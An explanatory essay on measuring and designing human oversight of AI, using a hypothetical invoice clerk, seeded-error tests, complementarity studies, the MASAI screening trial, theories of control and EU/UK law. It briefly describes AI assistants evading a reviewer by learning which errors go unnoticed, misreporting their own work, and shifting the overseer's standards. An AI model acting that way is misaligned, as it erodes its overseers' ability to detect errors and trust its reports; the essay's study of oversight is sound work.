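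These calculations assume that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the manager transposes digits in a few totals, the clerk may catch them all and still miss a plausible but wrong tax code. The choice of errors can determine the result, as it did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. An adaptive assistant makes the choice harder, because it learns to avoid the mistakes the clerk corrects and keeps making the ones she overlooks. Seeding errors from the assistant's first month would make her look better at catching its current mistakes than she is. Copies of errors that auditors recently found in approved drafts would be more realistic.

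Peh and colleagues first tried asking the AI to include a false statement in its draft. The AI refused and sometimes explained why, which exposed the attempt to plant an error. They now use a program to insert errors after the AI has replied. These errors are modeled on common mistakes in machine-written summaries, such as omissions and unsupported additions.

Planting errors can also change how carefully people check. Adding 50 errors to 1,000 drafts that already contain five makes errors 11 times as common, and the clerk may start looking harder, which would raise the measured catch rate above her usual one. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that finding an AI's citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Planting fewer errors, spread over several months, would affect the clerk's checking less, but measuring her catch rate would take longer.

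People could pass a test made up only of errors by rejecting everything, so Peh and colleagues also include statements that are surprising but true. For the clerk, the equivalent would be a supplier's genuine change of bank details. Before it pays the invoices, the company must also remove any planted errors she misses. It must keep them out of the assistant's training data too, because the assistant could otherwise learn from mistakes it never made.

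### Auditing what people accepted

Seeded errors measure how many errors the clerk would catch, but not how many the assistant makes. To find errors she missed, a second person can check a random sample of the drafts she approved. This person should work from the original invoices without seeing the assistant's codes, which could mislead the second person too.

In the scenario where the clerk only checks less, she approves about 980 drafts in the sixth month, and 85 of them are wrong. An audit of 100 approved drafts would typically find about nine errors. That gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 16% for the error rate among all approved drafts, or between about 41 and 161 errors. She corrects 15 errors that month, so her catch rate on real errors is between 9% and 27%. The estimate is rough, but it rules out the 80% she achieved in her first month.

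Audits are much less useful for confirming that few errors are being missed. If the only change is that the system has improved, 2.5 of the 980 approved drafts are wrong, and an audit of 100 will find no errors about three-quarters of the time. But that result is also consistent with an error rate of up to 3%, or about 29 missed errors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, the auditor would need to check about 1,000 drafts and find no errors, which is more than the clerk approves in a month.

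The company can get more from an audit by sampling more heavily where errors do the most harm, for example by checking every changed bank detail but only a few stationery bills. It then needs to report the groups separately or weight the results to avoid distorting the overall estimate. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and by that standard one missed fraud matters more than 50 miscoded envelope bills.

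The effort such tests take is a problem for regulators too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical testing, which takes a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that the clerk has permission to stop a payment, but not that she would notice one she ought to stop.

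According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies use artificial tasks and indirect measures. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and few studies followed how reliance develops over time. For an adaptive system, the company would need to repeat its seeded tests and audits, because last spring's catch rate may not apply to the errors the assistant makes now.

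| Measure | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Agreement or override rate | How often does the person accept the system's output? |
| Switching rate | How often does she give up her own answer for the system's? |
| Weight of advice | How far does she move her estimate towards the system's? |
| Review time | Did she have time to read the output at all? |
| RAIR and RSR | Does she change her mind when she should, and hold firm when she should? |
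| Reliance and discrimination loss | Does she follow the system too often, or in the wrong cases? |
| d′ and criterion | Can she tell errors from correct outputs, and how much evidence does she need before she acts? |
| Survival rate of an agent's work | How much of what the agent produced did people keep? |
| Share of activity reviewed | How much of the agent's work does anybody see? |
| Seeded errors | What share of errors like these does she catch? |
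| Audit of accepted work | How many real errors got past her? |

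## When fewer interventions make a better team

An audit of approved drafts finds the errors the clerk missed, but not the ones she introduced by changing correct drafts. To learn whether her review improves the assistant's work, the company has to compare the finished invoices with the assistant's original drafts.

A person and a system are complementary when they do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this synergy in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and distinguish it from augmentation, in which the person does better with the system than without it. A test of complementarity must therefore compare people alone, the system alone, and both together.

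The first two rows below come from an experiment they discuss, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both tasks. The third row repeats the results for Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the better AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Judging job applicants' maths ability | 72.3% | about 85% | 74.4% |

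Only the bird task shows complementarity. On the hotel reviews, people made the AI's verdicts worse. Without the middle column, the reviews would look like the best partnership, because the AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points there, compared with nine for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues still consider the two-arm comparison, which omits that column, appropriate where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

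### Errors fixed and right answers spoiled

Suppose that each time the clerk wrongly changes a right draft, the result is an error as bad as one of the assistant's own. The share of wrong drafts is e before she reviews them and e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f afterwards. Her review therefore improves accuracy only when she fixes more drafts than she spoils:

e·h > (1 − e)·f

She easily met this condition in her first month. If the assistant's error rate falls to 1% and her habits stay the same, she no longer meets it, because there are few errors left to fix and almost 1,000 correct drafts she could spoil.

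| Per 1,000 invoices | e = 10%, h = 80%, f = 2% | e = 1%, h = 80%, f = 2% | e = 1%, h = 45%, f = 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors fixed | 80 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Right drafts spoiled | 18 | 19.8 | 1.2 |
| Wrong after review | 38 | 21.8 | 6.7 |

With her first-month habits, the break-even error rate is f ÷ (h + f), or about 2.4%. Below that rate, the company's books would be more accurate if she approved everything unread.

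The team would do better still if she kept reading every draft but changed only the ones she was surest were wrong, as in the last column. This would take no extra skill, because her sensitivity, d′, would still be about 2.9 and only her threshold for acting would change. She would make about six changes instead of 28, and the finished invoices would contain fewer errors than if she left the assistant's drafts alone or reviewed them more actively. A manager watching the log would see her corrections fall by about four-fifths.

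The same calculation makes her review look less useful in the version of her sixth month where only the system had improved. She fixed 10 errors that month and changed 9.9 correct drafts. If those changes did as much harm as the errors would have, her careful reading of 1,000 drafts left the books about as accurate as before.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) reaches a similar result with a person who is right 60% of the time and an aid that is right 70% of the time. If her decision to take the advice is unrelated to whether it is right, her accuracy rises linearly from 60% to 70% as she takes more of it, so using her discretion only lowers her accuracy. To gain from it, she has to be better than chance at telling which advice is wrong, by the margin given in the condition above.

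### What the experiments found on average

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had all three arms and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be combined into one estimate.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is strict because researchers learn which partner was better only from the results, and when the two perform similarly, chance partly determines which one scores higher.

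Decision tasks, in which people choose among fixed options, showed a loss (g = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, showed a gain (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks include both work that people do better and routine filling-in that AI does at least as well. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

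Which partner was better alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat both partners (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the mathematical model in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), the amount of trust matters most when the partners are unequal. Someone who gives the aid too little weight performs about as well as they would without it, and someone who gives it too much performs about as well as the aid. If one partner is much better than the other, a small misjudgement is enough to make the pair worse than the better partner alone, but it has little effect if they are about equally good.

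Choosing an account code is a decision task, and the assistant may well become better at it than the clerk. Going by these averages, her review would then do harm. But the results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages can't predict what would happen in her office.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in October. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). This loss is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the studies are different and the confidence intervals overlap, so it doesn't mean that teams have got worse. Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20.

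Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone, so more than nine in ten can't show whether the person added anything. The agents may also have misread some of the papers, and the researchers' final check covered just 30 papers at each stage.

### Why people overrule good systems

The *In-Mind* article *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on the 2024 analysis and on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey about the disappointing results people get with highly reliable decision aids. It lists similar losses in medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching and sports betting, and describes them with the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it.

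The article offers several reasons. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and rubber-stamping feels wrong. They underestimate how accurate the system is, even after seeing the figures. They are also more likely to dismiss advice they think comes from an AI, even if they would accept it from a person. The underlying practical problem is that to overrule the system only when it is wrong, people need to know when that is, and most systems give little indication.

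Laboratory results fit this account. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people did a detection task with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the two more reliable aids improved their performance. People gave the aids too little weight, which was nearly the right policy when the aid was close to chance but wasted some of the benefit of an aid that was almost always right. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, also found that people used an aid less efficiently as it became more useful to them.

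This looks like the opposite of complacency, but both can happen. The people in these experiments had to answer every time, so ignoring the aid took no extra effort. The clerk can accept a draft by doing nothing, but has to act to change one. That probably lowers both her catch rate and her false-correction rate, and whether the office gains depends on which falls further. In the month when she was only checking less, her review was poor because it left 85 errors behind, but it still made the books slightly better, since she fixed 15 errors and spoiled at most 4.5 drafts.

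### Dividing the work and combining judgements

If people are bad at deciding case by case when to overrule a system, it may help to settle in advance who does what. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a finding to investigate further, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

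Users of coding agents already make most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions. The expertise they bring to the planning seems to matter. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a language model judged that it had met the user's goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices at the task reached this in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices recovered to a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. So a person can contribute a lot without approving each step. However, these figures include no comparison with the agent or the person working alone, and the same transcripts were used to rate expertise and judge success.

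Another approach is to collect separate judgements and combine them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors. For example, if three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote will be right 97.2% of the time. If all three always make the same errors, the vote will be right only 90% of the time.

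An adaptive assistant could lose some of this advantage as it learns. If it picks up the clerk's mistakes along with her preferences, she has less to correct but is also less able to catch its errors. None of these studies measured that effect, but it follows from why mixed groups do well.

### Less reading by design: the Swedish trial

MASAI, the breast screening trial mentioned earlier, is the best example of people deliberately reducing their checking and measuring the result. It enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had their mammograms read by two radiologists, as is standard.

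Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, for the other half, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth fell at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The system flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

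For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the image once. But they saw the risk score from the start, which could have influenced that first reading. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

The researchers had evidence for their cutoff from earlier studies of past mammograms, in which the same version of the software gave the top score to 87–90% of the cancers that screening found. They also planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women, which required screening in the AI group to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, so the trial continued.

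*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

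| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers from far fewer readings, with no significant rise in false alarms. The result for interval cancers is more modest than it looks in the table. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That rules out a 20% increase but not a 10% increase, and it doesn't establish a decrease.

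The 76 extra cancers found also far exceed the drop in interval cancers, which was only about 11. Some of the others would probably have turned up at the next screening. Some might never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes a favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Earlier detection would produce that pattern, but small tumours are also the most likely to be harmless, so results from later screening rounds would be more convincing.

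MASAI had no arm for the AI alone or for one radiologist without AI, so it doesn't prove complementarity. It does show that a team can nearly halve its human effort with no measurable loss when someone chooses where to save the effort and then counts the misses. The clerk who gradually starts opening only one draft in four hasn't chosen which drafts to skip or counted the errors missed.

### Rare errors, appeals and skill

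The condition for useful review counts all mistakes equally, but critics of such comparisons object that a few mistakes matter far more than the rest. If an error costs £400 and a needless change costs £20, as before, a clerk facing a 1% error rate saves £3,200 a month by fixing eight errors and loses about £400 by spoiling 20 drafts. Her review more than doubles the number of mistakes but still saves more than it costs, even including £2,000 for her time. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this objection for fields such as radiology and bail decisions, and suggest weighting errors by their cost.

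The objection is sound, but it assumes that people catch the serious errors. Anthropic's testers approved about six of every seven dangerous commands, so how often people catch such errors needs measuring too. False corrections can also do serious harm, for example if the clerk releases a fraudulent payment that the assistant had rightly held. The MASAI researchers looked at severity. In the AI group, 38 of the interval cancers were larger or more advanced tumours, compared with 48 in the other group. These numbers are small, but they give no sign that saving work led to worse results in the most dangerous cases.

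Averages also describe how a system usually performs. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers want organisations to test people and algorithms together when the algorithm performs well, moderately and badly. A clerk who adds nothing in an ordinary month may still be needed after a faulty update. MASAI tested only one version of its software, so its results don't show how the radiologists would have coped with a worse one.

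A different objection is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. If the company refuses a supplier's invoice, the supplier should be able to contest the decision with someone who can reconsider it, and somebody should be accountable for the outcome. The In-Mind article calls taking people out of such decisions impractical and often ethically unacceptable, even though it is about how people make them less accurate.

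But neither purpose requires a person to review every draft. The supplier needs someone to look afresh at a disputed invoice, and most invoices are never disputed. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: checking single outputs as they happen, monitoring the whole system's results over weeks and redesigning or retraining it, and enforcing legal duties. Someone in either of the last two roles can answer for the company's invoices. If she has no real power in that role, though, she becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures she could not control. Some laws also require human oversight however accurate the system is, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

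Finally, a team that does well today may do worse once its human members are out of practice. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates don't cover skill retention, and the colonoscopy studies disagree about it. MASAI doesn't settle the question either, because its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they all kept reading without AI about half the time. A programme that used AI for every woman would give them no such practice. That is a good reason to measure people's unaided performance again after a few years, but not a reason for the clerk to make more corrections now. She gets her practice from working out the right code, and a needless change to a correct draft shows that she has worked it out wrongly.

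## Being in control of a system one rarely corrects

If an AI assistant is good enough that the clerk reviewing its drafts should leave most of them alone, her control over it can't consist in changing them. A clerk who approved every draft unread would leave much the same log, but few people would say she was in control. Unlike her, a clerk who is in control would step in if the assistant went wrong.

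### Control on standby

Virtual control, as the philosopher Philip Pettit calls it, requires no action while things go well. Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, imagines someone whose job is to make sure nobody enters a workplace by a particular door. He can watch the door all day, which is active control. He can also read a book, as long as a noise will alert him to anyone trying to come in and he is ready to respond. If nobody tries, he has only read his book, but he has still done his job and expects to be paid. In another example, a cowboy lets the cattle wander and rides over only when some stray.

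Pettit developed the idea for ethics, to explain how people can act from friendship without constantly calculating whether they are doing right. If a friend asks for help moving out of an apartment, you agree without thinking about morality, but if the friend asks for help moving a body, a "red flag" goes up and you start to think (Pettit, 2024, *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*).

The doorkeeper has to notice an intruder and be ready to act. His job also implies that he can reach the door before the intruder is inside. For the clerk, virtual control therefore means that she would notice if the assistant went seriously wrong, would be ready to act, and could act in time.

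She needs all three, so the chances multiply. Suppose a faulty update leads the assistant to draft a payment to a fraudster. If she has a 90% chance of noticing, a 90% chance of acting once she has noticed, and a 90% chance of being quick enough, she has only a 73% chance of stopping the payment. That figure doesn't depend on how often such faults occur, so the company learns nothing about it from a year without one.

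A good record can't replace these conditions. Lovett and Pettit (2019) make a similar point about political freedom in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. A nineteenth-century wife with a kind husband might do as she liked, but only while he remained kind, because the law left him free to interfere. Lovett and Pettit conclude that real control over a powerful party has to hold whatever that party comes to want, and add that protection should be as strong as possible in each scenario, however unlikely.

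The comparison fits the software company better than the software, because the company can decide to change its product. If the clerk could do nothing about a bad update tomorrow, she is lucky that the assistant works well today, but she is not in control of it.

### Errors that make no noise

Pettit's doorkeeper can read on duty because he would hear an intruder. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that people who rely on habits must still watch for exceptions, so they never give a friend their full attention. Pettit replies that someone on standby doesn't have to check each time for red flags, as long as they respond when one appears.

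Someone who rarely corrects a system can still have virtual control over it, meaning that they would step in if they saw a problem. This works well when problems come to light without anyone checking for them, but only some invoice errors do. A supplier whom an AI assistant pays too little will phone, while one it pays too much may keep quiet or not notice. A clerk who stopped reading the assistant's drafts and waited for complaints could therefore have virtual control over underpayments but not overpayments.

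A different difficulty is that a cause supposedly on standby may have been active all along, as Hindriks (2021) argues in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*. Pettit uses virtual control to explain why social practices survive. In his account, people usually follow customs out of habit, and self-interest takes over only when a lot is at stake. One of his examples is a golfer who reconsiders her club membership when the fees rise, then stays because the club is useful for business. Hindriks points out that people often compare fees before they join, so self-interest was probably involved from the beginning.

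The clerk may also affect drafts that she never changes, if suppliers send clearer invoices because they know she queries vague ones. Hindriks's objection to Pettit's explanation of social practices means that the number of times a person steps in can understate her influence. It does not undermine the claim that standing by can be a form of control.

### Systems that answer to human reasons

Unlike virtual control, which describes one person's readiness to act, meaningful human control describes a whole arrangement of people and machines. The term comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe that many governments and scholars had endorsed the principle without a detailed theory of what it meant, and they set out to supply one.

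They first explain why having a person in the loop isn't enough. The person may be able to influence some parts of the process but not those that matter most morally. She may have too little information, like someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they take from the weapons researchers Horowitz and Scharre. She may also be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or misunderstand what the system can do.

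They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The clerk's assistant failed to track a relevant reason when it drafted 40 early payments to earn discounts, because it did not respond to the company's need for the money to pay Friday's wages.

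The tracing condition requires a system to be designed so that every outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand the system and answer for it, so naming someone on a form isn't enough. If the finance director bought the assistant without learning that it could pay bills by itself, and nobody told the clerk either, neither meets the condition.

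Neither condition requires anyone to intervene. In the weapons debate, some writers thought that careful planning beforehand was enough for control, while others insisted that a person decide on each attack close to the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that either view might be right, but argue that nobody can judge without first working out what control is. Their account builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. Delegating a decision to a machine doesn't automatically end human responsibility for it.

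The word "relevant" is broad. The company wants discounts, its staff want their wages, and its suppliers want prompt payment. Someone has to decide which of these the assistant should respond to before anyone can test whether it does.

### What an individual overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an individual overseer needs: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

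The clerk has causal power if she can stop a payment. She has access to knowledge if she can see the original invoice and understand it. She has self-control if she can act on her own judgement, which she may be unable to do at the end of a 12-hour day. Her intentions fit the role if she is trying to catch errors, but not if she only wants to empty the queue or is sharing the proceeds with a dishonest supplier.

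Gaube and colleagues draw on the first two conditions in their account of intervention. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They also hold that oversight must be deliberate and carried out by people the organisation has assigned and trained. By this standard, a colleague who prevents a loss by happening to spot a wrong payment while fetching a printout is not overseeing the system.

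How much an overseer needs to know depends on what the company expects her to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Each is more demanding than the one before. The clerk will notice if the assistant crashes even when she isn't checking its work, so she could be able to take over from it but unable to detect a plausible wrong code.

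Many users of AI agents can't get the information they need to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers leave oversight almost entirely to users, telling them to double-check outputs but giving them almost none of the tools to do so. Agents can also give misleading accounts of their own work. For example, if an agent reports that it has matched every invoice to an order, a clerk who can see only the report can't tell whether it is true, however carefully she reads it.

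### Five hard cases

The three accounts agree about a clerk who reads attentively, can stop a payment and works with a well-designed assistant, but they disagree about less favorable cases.

| The clerk | Virtual control | Tracking and tracing | Four conditions for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never needs to act, but would if necessary | Yes | Yes, if the assistant responds to the right reasons and someone can answer for it | Yes |
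| Would not notice a serious error | No | Possible for the company as a whole | No, for lack of knowledge, self-control or fitting intentions |
| Would notice, but too late | No | Possible for the company as a whole | No, for lack of causal power |
| Set good limits and then left | Only if something would call her back | Possible | No, while she is away |
| Has had her standards shaped by the assistant | Only over what she still regards as an error | Depends on whose reasons count | Unclear |

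A clerk who never needs to act is in the same position as the doorkeeper with his book. All three accounts allow that she can be in control, so none of them treats a low intervention rate as a failure in itself. But her employer cannot tell from that rate whether she is paying attention, because an inattentive clerk would have the same record until the system made an error. Deliberately inserting errors is one way to test whether she would catch them.

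The accounts differ most clearly over a clerk who would not notice a mistake. Suppose she approves everything unread, but the assistant responds well to the company's reasons, and the head of finance understands it and answers for it. The arrangement could satisfy tracking and tracing, although the clerk has no virtual control and fails as an overseer. The accounts don't contradict each other, because the company may control its payments even if she doesn't. But tracking also depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. If it would pay a convincing fraudster and nobody would stop it, the company's control has a gap too, even if no fraudster has written yet.

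A clerk who notices some of the assistant's errors too late may still have control over others. Suppose payments leave the bank within two hours and she reads the list the next morning. She can't prevent a wrong payment, but she can correct a wrong account code at any time before the books close at the end of the month. Whether she controls the assistant therefore depends on which errors are at issue and how long each can wait to be corrected.

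The case of **a clerk who set limits and left** resembles another of Pettit's comparisons, which Hindriks describes. A ball rolls straight between posts without touching them, but they would keep it on course if it veered. The posts are a standby cause, but they can't monitor the ball or adjust their position. A rule that blocks payments above £5,000 works the same way. It will stop a fraudulent payment of £50,000 while the clerk is on holiday, but it won't stop 20 false bills for £4,900 each, which come to £98,000.

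If somebody reviews the payments every week and can tighten the rule, the arrangement is closer to the doorkeeper's, and Baum and Laux would count that person's involvement as real control exercised in advance. If nobody does, the limits protect the company only against dangers the clerk thought of before she left. The clerk has a stronger claim to control by the standard of tracking and tracing. As long as the limits still fit the company's reasons, the assistant's conduct can be traced to a person who understood it, even though she is no longer watching.

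A clerk whose standards the assistant has shaped is the hardest case for all three accounts. She no longer sees "office expense" on a courier bill as an error, although she is attentive, has the invoice in front of her, can change the code and wants to do her job well. She meets the four conditions unless suitable knowledge includes knowledge of the right standard.

Virtual control has a similar weakness. In the theory Hindriks examines, people start to think about their interests when an outcome falls below the level they aspire to. Likewise, the clerk sees a red flag only when a draft falls below her own standard. And if the reasons that count for tracking were just her present preferences, an assistant could satisfy the tracking condition by changing those preferences.

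Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly avoid this by requiring the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. In an accounts office, those reasons would include keeping honest books by the company's policy, even if the clerk has got used to something else. Fischer and Ravizza require the process behind a decision to be the person's own, which is also meant to exclude manipulation. But none of these accounts defines how much influence from a system is too much.

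### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. Most of the clerk's suppliers are companies, which the article doesn't protect, but a self-employed decorator might be able to rely on it if the assistant refused her invoice and she needed the money for rent.

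An obvious way to evade the word "solely" is to have an employee click "approve". In guidance finalised in 2018, European data protection regulators said that human oversight of a decision must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the regulators still regard the decision as solely automated.

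In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to scores that one organisation produces and another uses. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

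This test measures how much the outcome depends on the score. Pettit's depends on what the person at the bank would do if the score were wrong. Their results can differ, because a loan officer who examines every case carefully will still nearly always follow a score that is nearly always right. Heavy dependence on a score is good evidence of token review if the score is often wrong, but much weaker evidence if it is accurate.

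The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers in April 2023, when it ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. The court also treated penalties that Ola's system deducted from drivers' earnings as automated decisions.

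Uber had people in the process, but it couldn't show that they were equipped to reach a different conclusion. Requiring such evidence is close to requiring Sterz and colleagues' conditions of knowledge and causal power, and it puts the burden of proof on the organisation that claims to have oversight.

The UK wrote a similar idea into statute in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The definition helps only a little, because "meaningful" still has to be interpreted case by case. The act also lets organisations make many more significant decisions automatically, provided that they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on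 sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires systems the act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

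These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Coding invoices isn't on the high-risk list, so the clerk's company won't have these duties on either date.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly covers what an overseer is able to do. An overseer could have every tool it lists and still approve each output unread. The regulators' guidance on the GDPR comes closer to addressing what overseers actually do. None of these laws sets a minimum number of overrides, which is sensible because a quota would encourage people to change correct decisions.

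### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

From 2014, Polish employment offices sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could receive. Software calculated the profile from personal details and interview answers. A clerk could change the result, so officially a person made the final decision.

Clerks could question the computed decisions but did so for fewer than 1 in 100, Jędrzej Niklas (2019) reported in *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch. He attributed this to too little time to consider the details, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the process was objective.

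The low correction rate alone doesn't prove that the oversight was nominal, because it doesn't show how often the software was wrong. Clerks could also have influenced a profile by recording an interview answer differently, which would not appear as an override.

Niklas's reasons are more informative than his figure. A clerk with no time to consider a case is unlikely to notice that the profile is wrong. One who thinks the software is objective may not look for errors, and one who fears her supervisor may not correct an error she finds. A clerk to whom all three reasons apply has the authority to change the profile and enough time to do so before it does harm, but she lacks two of the three conditions for virtual control. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she has formal causal power but lacks suitable knowledge and may not be free to act on her own judgement.

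The profiles would probably also fail the regulators' test under the GDPR, because the regulators' guidance describes an almost identical situation, in which an employee routinely applies a computed profile. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 without having to decide that question. It ruled that way because the government had specified the data to be collected in a ministerial regulation, when the constitution required a statute. The government abolished profiling the following year.

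### Rules that make bad systems respectable

Poland's scheme illustrates an objection by the legal and technology scholar Ben Green. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise systems governments shouldn't be using, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person is also convenient to blame when something goes wrong.

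Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. He calls this a move from human oversight to institutional oversight.

Green objects to assuming that human oversight works until somebody proves otherwise, and the experiments in which people approved dangerous commands or missed planted defects give him good reason to. People do sometimes oversee systems well, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did when their tool displayed the wrong scores. Such cases are consistent with his proposal, which permits oversight where there is evidence that it works.

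Defenders of the rules can also cite the Amsterdam case against Uber. The drivers had a claim because the law distinguished real human involvement from symbolic involvement, and Uber had to show which kind it had. This is a good argument for keeping a legal test of oversight, though the test helps people only after a decision has harmed them. Green's review would take place before anyone lost an account or a benefit.

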